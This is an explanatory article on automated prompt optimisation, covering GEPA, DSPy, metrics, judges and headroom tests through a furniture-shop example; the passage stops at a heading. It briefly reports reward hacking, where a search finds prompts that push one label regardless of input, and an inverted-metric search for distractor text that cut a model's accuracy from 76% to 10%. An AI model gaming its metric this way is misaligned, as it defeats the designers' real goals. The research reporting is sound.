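# Automated prompt optimisation: how language models rewrite their own instructions, and who then writes an AI system's behaviour

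## What a prompt optimiser does and where the idea came from

A prompt optimiser is a program that improves the written instructions of an AI system. A language model proposes new wording, and the program tests it on example tasks, uses a scoring rule to turn the results into a number, and keeps the wording that scores best. The prompt is everything a language model receives before it answers, and the part that applies to every request is called the system prompt. People used to write most prompts by hand, trying one phrasing after another, and a prompt optimiser automates that process.

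In *GEPA*, for example, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) worked with a system that answers questions needing facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It searches with the user's question, summarises the results, writes a second search query, summarises the new results, and answers. The instruction for writing the second query was one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." Their optimiser, also called GEPA, turned that line into roughly a page of advice.

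According to the new text, which nobody on the research team wrote, the first search tends to cover only one of the things the question is about. The missing article often concerns something broader that the summary mentions in passing, so a second search that only rewords the original question is wasted. The text gives an example in which the summary has the population of a small civil parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the query should be "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

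With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, the system's score on 300 new questions rose from 38 to 69 out of 100. The whole gain can't be credited to the page of advice, because GEPA rewrote the prompts for three of the system's four model calls. It left the second summariser's original line unchanged.

A language-model program is software like this, which calls a language model one or more times and runs ordinary code between the calls. Each call, with its own prompt, is a module. The seed prompt is the one from which optimisation starts, and a person usually writes it. Here it contained only an instruction, the written statement of what to do. Prompts can also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. MIPROv2, a rival optimiser in the same experiments, put up to four demonstrations into each prompt. One was a question about which league a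 footballer's team plays in, with reasoning and a good follow-up query. The executor model does the task, and the optimiser model proposes new prompts. The same model can do both, as Qwen3 8B did in some of the GEPA runs.

### The loop

The optimiser begins by running the program with its seed prompt on some examples and scoring the outputs. A rollout is one run on one example, including the scoring, and researchers measure how much work optimisation takes by the number of rollouts. The metric is the rule that turns an output into a numerical score. It might compare the output with a known answer, count how many software tests a piece of code passes, or use another language model, called a judge, to grade the output.

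Next the optimiser model proposes a change, following another prompt called the meta-prompt. GEPA's meta-prompt contains the current instruction, a few of the system's responses and feedback on them. It also includes a request to put all "niche and domain specific factual information" into the new version, because the executor may not have that information later. This is probably how Madeira got into the instruction.

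The program then runs with the new prompt. The optimiser keeps the prompt if the score goes up and discards it otherwise. To save money, GEPA does this in two stages. A new prompt must outscore the prompt it was rewritten from on three examples before the optimiser scores it on several hundred. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Prompt optimisers rely on measurement because even competent readers are bad at judging which of two prompts will work better. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared phrasings on grade-school mathematics problems with Google's PaLM 2-L. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8, while a longer sentence asking for much the same thing, with a clause about being sure of the answer, scored 58.8. The model is now outdated, but the reason for the method hasn't changed. An optimiser can select a wording by its score without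 an explanation of why it works.

Most of an optimiser's model calls go to scoring prompts rather than writing them. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a deliberately simple optimiser on the same questions as the Wikipedia example. It proposed twenty prompts and scored each on fifty examples, so fifty of every fifty-one calls went to evaluation.

The optimiser uses one set of examples for training, to propose candidates, and a second for validation, to choose the best one. The chosen candidate is then scored once on a third, held-out set. For the Wikipedia questions, Agrawal and colleagues used 150, 300 and 300 examples respectively. The 38 above is the unoptimised baseline, the program's score on those held-out questions with its seed prompts. A baseline whose prompts contain no demonstrations is called zero-shot.

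### The formal statement

In symbols, the optimiser looks for

$$\Pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m)\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \#\text{rollouts}\le B .$$

This is Chen's version of a formula from Agrawal and colleagues, with the rollout limit written out. $\Phi$ is the language-model program. $\Pi$ is the collection of its prompts, one per module, and $\Theta$ is the models' weights, the numbers set by training. $x$ is an input, and $m$ is the information used to score the output, such as the right answer or a set of tests. The metric $\mu$ returns a score between 0 and 1. $\mathcal{T}$ is the task distribution, which covers the cases the system is meant to handle, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The $\arg\max$ picks the prompts with the highest average score, and $B$ caps the number of rollouts. With a single system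 prompt and a reward of either 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the one in *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which picks the system prompt that makes a frozen model right most often.

Nobody has $\mathcal{T}$, so the optimiser works from a few hundred examples at best. A prompt can score better on those examples without scoring better on new ones, which is called overfitting.

The metric is also only a stand-in for what the designer wants, so a system can raise its score through behaviour that makes the outcome worse by the designer's own standard. This is called reward hacking. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, saw how it could happen in text classification. If the metric is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, the search may find a prompt that pushes the model towards one label whatever the input. They redesigned the metric to give a large extra reward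 when the model classifies an example correctly.

Even the best prompt may score barely higher than the seed prompt. The headroom, or how far a better prompt could raise the score, depends on both the model and the task. Gao and colleagues trained on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, with a small Qwen model, and neither their initial method nor GEPA improved the results. Agrawal and colleagues reported a ten-point gain from GEPA on the same competition with GPT-4.1 mini.

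In the formula, $\mu$ is the only measure of a good prompt. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by inverting the metric, so that GEPA searched for additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems. The additions could not contradict the task or remove anything needed to solve it. The winning prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into an ordinary request, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Mostly, the model printed the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of its answer. Few people would have predicted such a large drop from reading the prompt.

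Training the weights, by contrast, changes $\Theta$ and keeps $\Pi$ fixed. It normally uses gradients, which are calculations of how a small change in each weight would alter the result, so it requires access to the model's internals. An optimiser that works on text only needs to send prompts and read answers, which is all that the makers of many commercial models allow. It produces a document that a person can open and edit, rather than a changed set of numbers.

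Prompt optimisation can also need fewer rollouts than weight training. On Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts weights according to reward, 24,000 rollouts per task. GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 and scored higher on average, 54.9 to 48.9. GRPO still scored higher on the AIME, 38 to 32, so the result doesn't make weight training redundant. A prompt can supply facts and procedures, but the model has to use them with abilities its weights already hold.

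### Where the idea came from

The first automatic searches did not require prompts to be readable. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for good prompts in order to measure what a model already knew. Their method used gradients to estimate which replacement token (a word or piece of a word) would most raise the probability of the right answer, tried the most promising candidates, and kept the best. For judging film reviews with a model called RoBERTa, it produced "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which scored 91.4%, compared with 85.2% for a sensible handwritten prompt.

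Two years later Deng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small network to generate prompts, which removed the need for gradients from the executor. One prompt it produced was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When they restricted the search to fluent text, the score for preserving content fell from 72.1 to 52.4 on a task of rewriting reviews in the opposite sentiment. They also reran AutoPrompt with only sixteen examples per class, and it did worse than a handwritten prompt, so its earlier win seems to have depended on plentiful data. Still, the best prompt for models from 2020 to 2022 often wasn't ordinary language.

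Readable prompts arrived when models became able to write instructions themselves. In *Instruction Induction* (May 2022), Honovich, Shaham and colleagues showed models five input-output pairs, told them a friend had produced the outputs by following an instruction, and asked what the instruction was. They tested each reply by having a model carry it out. Over 24 simple tasks, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, reached 65.7% of human performance. The original GPT-3 reached 9.8% and often gave useless replies such as "The friend's output was:".

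*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, November 2022) added a selection step. Its method, APE, had a model write many candidate instructions, scored them all, and kept the best one. APE matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 of those tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tried having the model rewrite the best candidates over several rounds, but found that this added little and left it off by default.

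Later methods differ in what the optimiser model gets to see and in which candidates survive. Agrawal and colleagues review most of them:

- ProTeGi, May 2023: Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, had a model criticise a prompt's failures in words, then edit the prompt to meet the criticism.
- OPRO, September 2023: Yang and colleagues listed earlier prompts with their scores in the meta-prompt and asked for a better one. The search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2 on their mathematics problems.
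- Promptbreeder, September 2023: in *Promptbreeder* (2023), Fernando and colleagues evolved task prompts and also the "mutation prompts" that rewrite them.
- EvoPrompt, 2024: Guo and colleagues applied evolutionary algorithms to a population of prompts.
- DSPy, 2024: Khattab and colleagues built a framework in which developers write the program and an optimiser fills in the prompts, at first mostly by finding good demonstrations.
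- MIPROv2, 2024: Opsahl-Ong and colleagues searched over instructions and demonstrations together, using a statistical model of which combinations were likely to score well.
- TextGrad, 2025: Yuksekgonul and colleagues passed written criticism backwards through a program, in imitation of the way training passes errors back through a network.
- GEPA, 2025: a model reads records of the program's runs and rewrites one module's prompt at a time, while the optimiser keeps any candidate that does best on at least one example.

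The methods in this list did not improve steadily. Chen's plain optimiser is essentially the 2022 propose-and-select method without the later additions. In a single run on GPT-4.1 mini, it matched GEPA's average over six benchmarks with fewer than half the rollouts, though GEPA scored six points higher on the Wikipedia questions.

Optimised prompts did become readable, and this brought a new difficulty, because a readable prompt contains decisions. The seed prompt for the answering module in the Wikipedia system asked only for an answer from the question and the two summaries. The version GEPA produced with GPT-4.1 mini also tells the model to correct the summaries from its own knowledge where they look incomplete or wrong. A variant of GEPA, starting from the same line with Qwen3 8B, produced a prompt that forbids outside knowledge in one paragraph and invites it in another. The owner of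 a question-answering system would expect to decide whether it may overrule its sources, but here a search for a higher score decided, differently in each case. If a program writes the instructions, what is left for people to write, and can they trust the resulting text and take responsibility for it?

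## Writing the task, the examples and the metric

People still have to describe the task, collect some examples and define the metric before an optimiser can start. DSPy, a free Python framework that includes MIPROv2 and GEPA, keeps these three things separate from the wording of the prompt. It has more than 7.5 million downloads a month, and its users include Databricks, Shopify and Dropbox.

In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) compared writing prompts by trial and error to setting a classifier's weights by hand. They wanted developers to state only what each step should do.

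### Declaring the task

Suppose an online furniture shop wants a model to sort complaints by urgency and draft a short reply to each. In DSPy the developer starts with a signature, which declares the inputs and outputs:

```python
class HandleComplaint(dspy.Signature):
    """Rate the urgency of a complaint and draft a reply."""
    complaint: str = dspy.InputField()
    urgency: Literal["low", "medium", "high"] = dspy.OutputField()
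    reply: str = dspy.OutputField(desc="one or two sentences")

handle = dspy.Predict(HandleComplaint)
```

The line in triple quotes is the instruction. The field names also affect the output, because they go into the prompt. DSPy's beginners' example is a program that writes haiku, and renaming its output field from `haiku` to `limerick` is enough to get a limerick.

The last line puts the signature into a module, which determines how the model is called. With `Predict`, the model produces the outputs directly. `ChainOfThought` makes it write out its reasoning first, and `ReAct` lets it use tools in a loop. The developer can switch modules without changing the signature.

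Everything else is ordinary Python, which a prompt optimiser does not change. For example, the shop might add two lines that text the duty manager whenever `urgency` is "high".

Before any optimisation, DSPy turns the signature into a prompt along these lines:

```
Your input fields are:
1. `complaint` (str):
Your output fields are:
1. `urgency` (Literal['low', 'medium', 'high']):
2. `reply` (str): one or two sentences
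...
In adhering to this structure, your objective is:
    Rate the urgency of a complaint and draft a reply.
```

The dots stand for a template that shows the model how to label each field in its answer. The complaint follows in a second message. According to DSPy's *Adapters*, the framework looks for the labels in the model's answer, checks `urgency` against the three permitted words, and by default repeats the request in another format if it can't read the answer.

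A developer could have written just `complaint -> urgency, reply`. DSPy would then have supplied the instruction, in the same "Given the fields..., produce the fields..." form as the line GEPA started from in the Wikipedia system. Either way, the prompt contains nothing about what makes a complaint urgent or what a reply may promise.

### The examples

The shop's staff label some past complaints:

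| | Complaint | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lamp smells of burning when it's on. | high |
| 2 | The cushions are darker than in the photo. | low |
| 3 | THIRD EMAIL!! Where is my catalogue??? | low |
| 4 | One rail of the cot has a crack. No rush, but could you send a spare? | high |
| 5 | The table came with three legs, and we have guests in ten days. | medium |
| 6 | You charged me twice for one chair. I want my money back. | medium |
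| 7 | The bookcase came off the wall last night. Nobody hurt. Refund me. | high |
| 8 | The sofa is five days late and nobody answers the phone. | medium |
| 9 | The drawer squeaks. Could I have some money back? | low |
| 10 | I returned the rug three weeks ago and still have no refund. | medium |

The angriest customer here gets "low" and the most polite one gets "high". Somebody at the shop decided that the labels should be based on danger, not tone, and so far that decision exists only in the labels themselves.

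Ten cases are enough for an illustration but too few for most other purposes. Khattab and colleagues allow for training sets of "a handful" of examples, though more data permits stronger optimisation. Usually only the final output needs a label, and sometimes nothing does. The 800 inputs for the haiku program in DSPy's *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* are unlabelled because the metric checks each poem against rules.

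The published example closest to the furniture shop is DSPy's *Tutorial* on messages to a facilities company. In it, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, sorts each message by urgency, sentiment and subject. The tutorial splits the 200 labelled messages into 66 for training, 66 for validation and 68 held out for testing.

### The metric

The simplest metric for the shop is exact match:

```python
def metric(gold, pred, trace=None):
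    return gold.urgency == pred.urgency
```

Here `gold` is the labelled example and `pred` is the program's output. A metric can also return a number, or a number with a written comment. If the metric crashes on an example, DSPy by default scores that example 0 and continues, according to DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*. A bug in the metric can therefore produce the same low scores as a bad prompt.

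Exact match gives every mistake a zero, whether the burning lamp or the squeaky drawer is wrongly rated "medium". If the shop worries more about missed dangers than false alarms, it has to write that into the metric, perhaps by giving half credit for a rating one step too high and none for one too low.

With a signature, examples and a metric, the developer can compile the program, which in DSPy means running an optimiser on it. The basic optimiser in the original version runs the program on the training examples, records each module's inputs and outputs, and discards the runs that fail the metric. The remaining records become demonstrations in the prompts. More elaborate optimisers search for the best combination of demonstrations, use them to train the model's weights, or build several versions of the program and combine their outputs by voting.

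Khattab and colleagues tried this on grade-school mathematics with GPT-3.5. The plain program got 24% of 300 development questions right. One round of compiling raised that to 44%, and a second round, which used the first compiled program to generate the demonstrations, raised it to 64.7%. In the prompts, they found demonstrations that used the answer field for reasoning before giving the answer. The metric accepted these because it checked only the last number in the output. This did no harm, because the task required only a correct final number.

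An equivalent case would matter more to the furniture shop. Suppose the program rates complaint 7 "high" and replies "We'll refund you today." This run passes under exact match on urgency, so the optimiser may put the reply into the prompt as an example for all later replies.

So the reply needs its own score, and comparing it with one correct answer wouldn't work because many different replies would be fine. The usual solution is a judge with a rubric, a written list of what to look for. The shop's rubric might include whether the reply deals with the customer's actual problem and tells them what happens next.

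Judges have design choices that are easy to overlook. DSPy's built-in judge for comparing an answer with a reference gives a score between 0 and 1 in an ordinary evaluation. During optimisation it returns only pass or fail, with a default threshold of 0.66, so answers scoring 0.70 and 0.95 count the same.

A judge model may also fail to apply its rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by keeping the model's response fixed and reversing the criterion in the rubric. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with responses from a Gemma model and 32.2% with responses from a LLaMA model. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been poor reversals, but it would take a great many to explain figures this low. Anyone who writes a rubric can run the same check on a few dozen cases.

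### A requirement the metric leaves out

Suppose replies must not promise refunds, because only the shop's accounts team can approve them. The metric bases 60% of the score on urgency and 40% on the judge's helpfulness rating. Of three candidate prompts, A, B and C, only A contains the refund rule. The figures for these prompts are invented.

| Prompt | Urgency correct | Helpfulness | Refunds promised | Score, no refund rule | Score, rule worth 20% | Score, 0 for any promise |
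|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.760 | 0.810 | 0.760 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.820 | 0.775 | at most 0.600 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.880 | 0.825 | at most 0.600 |

Under the original metric, B scores higher than A. Four of the ten customers want money, and the judge rates replies that promise it as more helpful. An optimiser that started from A would drop the refund rule and record an improvement. Even if promising refunds didn't affect the judge's ratings, the optimiser could still drop the rule, because deleting it wouldn't lower the score.

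Adding the refund rule to the score only partly fixes the problem. In the next column, urgency counts for 50%, helpfulness for 30% and keeping the refund rule for 20%. A now beats B, but C beats them both, because one more correct urgency label and some friendlier replies outweigh four promises the shop can't keep. Any weighted sum determines how much improvement on one measure makes up for failure on another, whether or not the person choosing the weights thought of it that way.

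DSPy's *Tutorial* on privacy uses such a sum. A small model rewrites a user's request before sending it to a more powerful outside model, and is supposed to remove personal details. The score is the average of answer quality, which is 0 or 1, and the share of personal details kept private. A good answer obtained by revealing half the user's details therefore scores 0.75, while a poor answer obtained by revealing none scores 0.5. Some users would accept that trade, but others would strongly object.

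Averages can also obscure how easy some points are to earn. In the facilities tutorial, a third of the score comes from checking ten subject categories one by one. A program that never named any category would still get 0.9 on that part for a message that belonged to just one, which makes the unoptimised score of 75.4% look less impressive.

The last column of the table uses a stricter design, in which any reply that promises a refund scores 0, even if everything else is right. Khattab and colleagues give an example in which an answer must both match the label and appear in the retrieved text. The haiku metric also gives 0 to any poem that names its season outright. The program scored only 30% at first because nobody had told the model about this rule.

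Giving a reply zero for a forbidden promise may still not rule out the prompt that produced it. One such reply in ten lowers the average by at most 0.1, and high enough scores on the other nine can make up for that. A function that scores one reply at a time can't reliably rule out a prompt unless the penalty is far larger than anything the prompt could gain on other replies. If the rule is absolute, the shop should reject every candidate prompt that breaks it on any example. It should also check each reply in ordinary code before sending it, since a clean record on past complaints doesn't guarantee that the next reply will follow the rule.

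### Written feedback

GEPA can use more than a number. The metric may return a written explanation with the score, and the optimiser model reads it when it revises the prompt. DSPy's developers argue that this lets the optimiser work out why the system got the score it did, and so find good prompts in very few rollouts. A version for the shop could look like this, with two judges behind `promises_refund` and `helpfulness`:

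```python
def metric(gold, pred, trace=None, pred_name=None, pred_trace=None):
    if promises_refund(pred.reply):
        return dspy.Prediction(score=0.0, feedback=
            "Never promise a refund. Only the accounts team can approve one.")
    right = gold.urgency == pred.urgency
    score = 0.6 * right + 0.4 * helpfulness(gold.complaint, pred.reply)
    return dspy.Prediction(score=score, feedback=
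        f"The urgency is {gold.urgency}. Go by danger and loss, not tone.")
```

The reasoning behind the labels is now written out, and the optimiser model can copy it into the prompt. This makes the feedback function a second place where people state what they want, and it can conflict with the first. If the shop mentioned refunds in the feedback but left them out of the score, the optimiser model would probably write the rule into one prompt and could drop it from the next without lowering the score. If the rule were only in the score, the optimiser model would get a zero and have to guess why. DSPy's evaluation tool ignores the feedback text, so a reviewer who looks only at scores won't know what the text contained.

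When the feedback lacks detail, the optimiser model invents its own. In the facilities tutorial, the feedback on a wrong urgency rating gives the wrong label, the right label and a suggestion to think about how to reach it. From three messages and such comments, GPT-5 wrote a page of rules. They defined high urgency as needing action within 24 to 48 hours and medium as within one to two weeks, although neither the signature nor the feedback had mentioned deadlines. GEPA discarded the new prompt because it only tied with the old one on those three messages. With a slightly better result, the prompt and its deadlines would have remained under consideration.

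Its next proposal, for the sentiment module, told the model to choose among five labels, although the signature allows only three. The first proposed prompt in the privacy tutorial also added an instruction that nobody had requested. It told the small model to leave out or rephrase anything illegal or unethical in the user's request.

### Finding out what you want

All this assumes that the shop knows its own requirements. DSPy's developers say of writing a good metric, "Getting this right on the first try is unlikely", and the research supports them.

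In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build checks for a program that picks out well-known names from tweets. The participants marked outputs good or bad, while a tool called EvalGen proposed checks and chose the ones that best agreed with the marks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading kept leading them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

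Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of failure, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most of the entries were proper nouns. One gave bad marks to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

Participants who agreed on the wording of a rule could still mean different things by it. Everyone wanted a rule against hashtags, but one participant meant that the program should ignore a company that appeared only as "#Nike", while another was happy with "Nike" as long as the symbol was gone. EvalGen gave both the same line of code, which suited only the second. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The furniture shop can expect the same trouble the first time a reply says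 "we'll look into a refund for you".

This was a small study of experienced developers, who had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Their criteria might have settled with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria were changing in response to the outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce new outputs. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, found much the same with twelve practitioners who were scoring essays, CVs, product listings or simulated patients. Three people worked on both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent confirmation. The later participants also struggled to control a judge by rewording its prompt. One wanted a fixed rule to cap the score of short essays, but the tool couldn't enforce one.

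A model can help write the list of criteria, but it does better when a person edits the list. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with a fully automatic tool on product descriptions. The automatic tool's nine checks caught 49% of the bad outputs. EvalGen, using criteria the researchers had defined themselves, caught 73% with four checks and had the same rate of false alarms. On summaries of medical calls, the two tools tied, and both missed two thirds of the bad outputs.

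Labels can be unreliable even when the criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers weighed originality, clarity and the other criteria much as before, but the reliability of their ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. For any one person, a change of less than 4.4 points on the ten-point scale could have been noise.

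Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to pick new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the unchanged idea had gone up by 0.44, so they concluded that the tuning had achieved nothing lasting. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the 0.44 rise wasn't statistically significant and the corrected result is uncertain enough that a small real gain is possible. Mixing a few old cases in with the new ones, as they suggest, is still an easy and sensible way to check whether people give the old cases the same marks as before.

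People also leave some requirements out of their prompts. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They took some from existing prompts and had a model suggest others by imagining failures and studying real ones. Human annotators then picked out the requirements that mattered.

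The tested models met 41% of the requirements almost every time without being told. They were good at guessing formatting requirements but bad at guessing conditional ones, which apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. They met only 23% of the conditional requirements that reliably. The shop's refund rule is also conditional, since it applies only when a customer wants a refund.

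Writing every requirement into the prompt didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o followed a requirement about 99% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but only 85% of the time when the prompt listed nineteen. Newer models probably follow long lists better.

Changing the metric helped more. Yang and colleagues ran the same optimiser twice on prompts with nineteen requirements, using Llama 3.3 70B. In the first run a judge gave each output a general mark from 1 to 10 for how well it followed the prompt. In the second, the metric checked every requirement separately, including any that the prompt left out. On new inputs, the share of requirements met changed as follows:

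| Task | Original prompt | General mark | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4% | 80.4% | 84.2% |
| Travel advice | 80.3% | 78.5% | 81.1% |
| Product descriptions | 83.5% | 86.8% | 91.3% |

The difference for travel advice is too small to mean much, but the other two are substantial. The second run had an advantage, though, because it optimised the same thing the researchers later measured. A team gains the same advantage when it puts its real requirements into the metric.

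Yang and colleagues then built an optimiser that selects which requirements to include in the prompt. It shortened the prompts by more than 40% and improved the results on all three tasks, often by deleting instructions that the model followed anyway. Those deletions were fairly safe because the metric still covered the deleted requirements. The shop could likewise let an optimiser delete its refund rule, provided that the metric still covered refunds and the examples included enough customers asking for them.

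## Testing whether a better prompt can help at all

Once the furniture shop has its labelled complaints and its metric, it would do better to measure the headroom, meaning how much a better prompt could raise the score, before running an optimiser. Some candidate prompt always scores highest on a small set of examples, so an optimiser will return one even if it is no real improvement. If the seed prompt was already about as good as wording can make it, the shop pays for thousands of model calls and gets a longer prompt that somebody has to read and maintain, and that may do worse than the old one.

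A failed run is also hard to interpret, because the optimiser may have been poor, the metric may have been too coarse, or no wording would have helped. Measuring headroom beforehand takes much less compute than a full run and makes it easier to tell these causes apart.

### Real differences and luck

Two prompts can get different scores because one is better or because the model happened to answer differently. Gao and colleagues worked out how to separate the two. Take one question with a right-or-wrong answer, $N$ prompts and $M$ answers under each prompt. Let $p_n$ be the chance of a right answer under prompt $n$, and $\bar p$ the average of these chances. The expected variance of the $N$ observed scores is

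$$\underbrace{\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\cdot\frac{\text{average of }p_n(1-p_n)}{M}}_{\text{luck}}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{average of }(p_n-\bar p)^2}_{\text{real differences between prompts}} .$$

The luck term shrinks as the number of answers grows, but the real differences stay the same size. With several questions, the luck term shrinks in proportion to the total number of answers.

Chance alone can make equally good prompts score very differently. Suppose each of ten prompts gives a 70% chance of a right answer, and the model answers 20 questions once under each prompt. The highest and lowest scores will typically be about 30 percentage points apart.

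Gao and colleagues measured both the real differences between prompts and the effect of luck, using 16 system prompts and 128 answers per question from a small Qwen model. The real differences were larger than the effect of luck on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise constraints on its output, but smaller on AIME problems. Consistent with this, the two optimisation methods that had failed on the AIME both raised scores on IFBench.

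They then optimised a prompt for one AIME problem at a time, using ten different problems. The more the initial prompts really differed in how well they did on a problem, the more optimisation raised the score on it. A better prompt could therefore help with some problems individually, but the gains disappeared in the average over all 30 because a prompt that helped with one problem could hurt with another. A system prompt has to serve every input, so optimisation is usually more likely to help on a task made up of similar cases than on a mixed one.

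### How often optimisation pays off

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The methods were APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder, an imitation of DSPy, and PROSE, their own optimiser, which penalises prompts for their worst failures. Of the 72 runs, 49% ended with a prompt that scored below zero-shot.

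HelpSteer2, a public collection of requests to AI assistants, stood out among the tasks because all six methods had higher average scores than zero-shot, by up to 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to format, since the model could produce the kind of output that scored well but didn't do so by default.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the 49% includes HelpSteer2, but the figure must cover all four tasks. Thirty-five failures in 72 runs is 49%, while no number of failures in the 54 runs without HelpSteer2 rounds to 49% (26 gives 48% and 27 gives 50%). If every HelpSteer2 run succeeded, 65% of the runs on the other three tasks failed. "Coin flip" is slightly misleading, because the figure averages one task where optimisation worked with three where it probably did harm more often than good.

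The results were different when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Amazon's Nova Lite. On HelpSteer2, five of the six methods now averaged below zero-shot, and the sixth, Promptbreeder, gained only 2.1 points. Across all four tasks, seven of the 24 averages were above zero-shot, three matched it and 14 were below. PROSE did not beat zero-shot on any task. Zhang and colleagues advise teams to retest after every model update.

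Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the prompts in a program depend on each other. If the best prompt for one module changes with the prompt in another, a team has to optimise them together, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. They took ten prompts for each of two modules and tried all 100 pairings, using 18,000 evaluations. Suppose one module's new prompt adds 3 points and the other's adds 2. If the prompts don't interact, using both adds 5 points, and any other result counts as interaction.

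The interaction was never statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.52), which supports optimising modules separately. But the test covered only pairs of modules and the prompts in the sample. A prompt that changed the first module's output format would affect a second module that expected the old format.

The whole study is similarly limited, because the optimisers had only 20 training questions and both models were mid-range. Zhang and colleagues question tools such as TextGrad and DSPy, but they ran only the "DSPy-style" stand-in. They didn't run GEPA either, so their results are weak evidence about optimisers that read written feedback on failures.

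### A ten-minute test

Zhang and colleagues suggest a quick check before anyone pays for optimisation:

1. Generate 10 to 20 candidate prompts.
2. Score the candidates and the zero-shot prompt on 20 held-out questions.
3. Optimise only if the best candidate beats zero-shot by at least 2 points.

For a program with several modules, they would first spend about $80 on a version of the interaction test to find out whether the team can treat the modules separately.

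A test of 20 questions can't reliably detect a 2-point difference between two prompts. If answers are marked right or wrong, each question is worth 5 points, so the two scores can't differ by exactly 2 points. If the prompts lead to different results on a fifth of the questions, a team would need nearly 4,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain at the usual 5% significance level.

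Graded scores make gains easier to detect. If the gap between two prompts has a standard deviation of 10 points from question to question, about 200 questions can detect a 2-point gain, and 20 questions can detect a gain of about 6. Picking the best of many candidates also favours lucky ones. Under the same assumption, the best of 20 prompts that are no better than the original would pass the test about seven times in ten.

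The test is still useful for finding large effects, and would probably have detected the 6.8-point gain on HelpSteer2. When the best candidate is only 2 or 3 points ahead, it makes sense to score it again on a couple of hundred fresh questions, which is still far cheaper than an optimisation run.

Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because the candidate prompts can only contain what their writer knew. If a model writes 20 variations on the shop's seed prompt, none of them will include the refund rule unless somebody supplies it.

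### Problems that wording can't fix

A low score may have a cause that no prompt can fix. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) argue that prompt optimisation can correct misunderstandings about format and instructions, but can't make up for missing knowledge or for output that gets cut off.

They tested cut-off output by limiting Qwen3.8-Flash, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to 150 tokens. Its score fell to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the six methods raised it.

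To test whether a better prompt can make up for missing knowledge, they used 90 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many fields. GEPA added rules to its prompts about chemical notation and when a certain approximation in physics applies. With every method, the model still answered only two or three of 30 held-out questions correctly, and a second round with 100 questions found no significant difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GEPA ran for 28 iterations and accepted no rewrites.

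However, prompts can supply facts, as the Madeira example showed. If the training examples or feedback contain the missing knowledge, an optimiser can copy it into the prompt. But when each exam question covers a different area of science, facts from a few past questions are unlikely to help with the next one.

Sometimes a model already does too well on a test for a better prompt to help. Qwen3.8-Flash solved all 60 AIME problems in Yang and Li's set, so its score could not improve, whereas in 2025 GEPA had added ten points to GPT-4.1 mini's score on the same competition.

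Results on three business-style tasks were also flat with this model. On financial analysis, GEPA changed the score by 0.0024, while repeated runs of one unchanged prompt on the same day varied by 0.007 either way. These small effects aren't very surprising, because Yang and Li normally used 5 examples to develop prompts, 8 to select among them and 20 for the final test, while the original GEPA experiments used hundreds.

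Some runs ended with scores far below the original prompt's. Three on the financial task fell from 0.67 to about 0.13, and one on contract extraction fell from 0.98 to 0.17. These runs shouldn't count against optimisers in general, because they all came from Yang and Li's own search method, which first alters the prompt according to rules about the model's supposed strengths and weaknesses. When the same search started from the unaltered prompt, none of its 12 runs collapsed.

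### The rubric in GEPA's prompt

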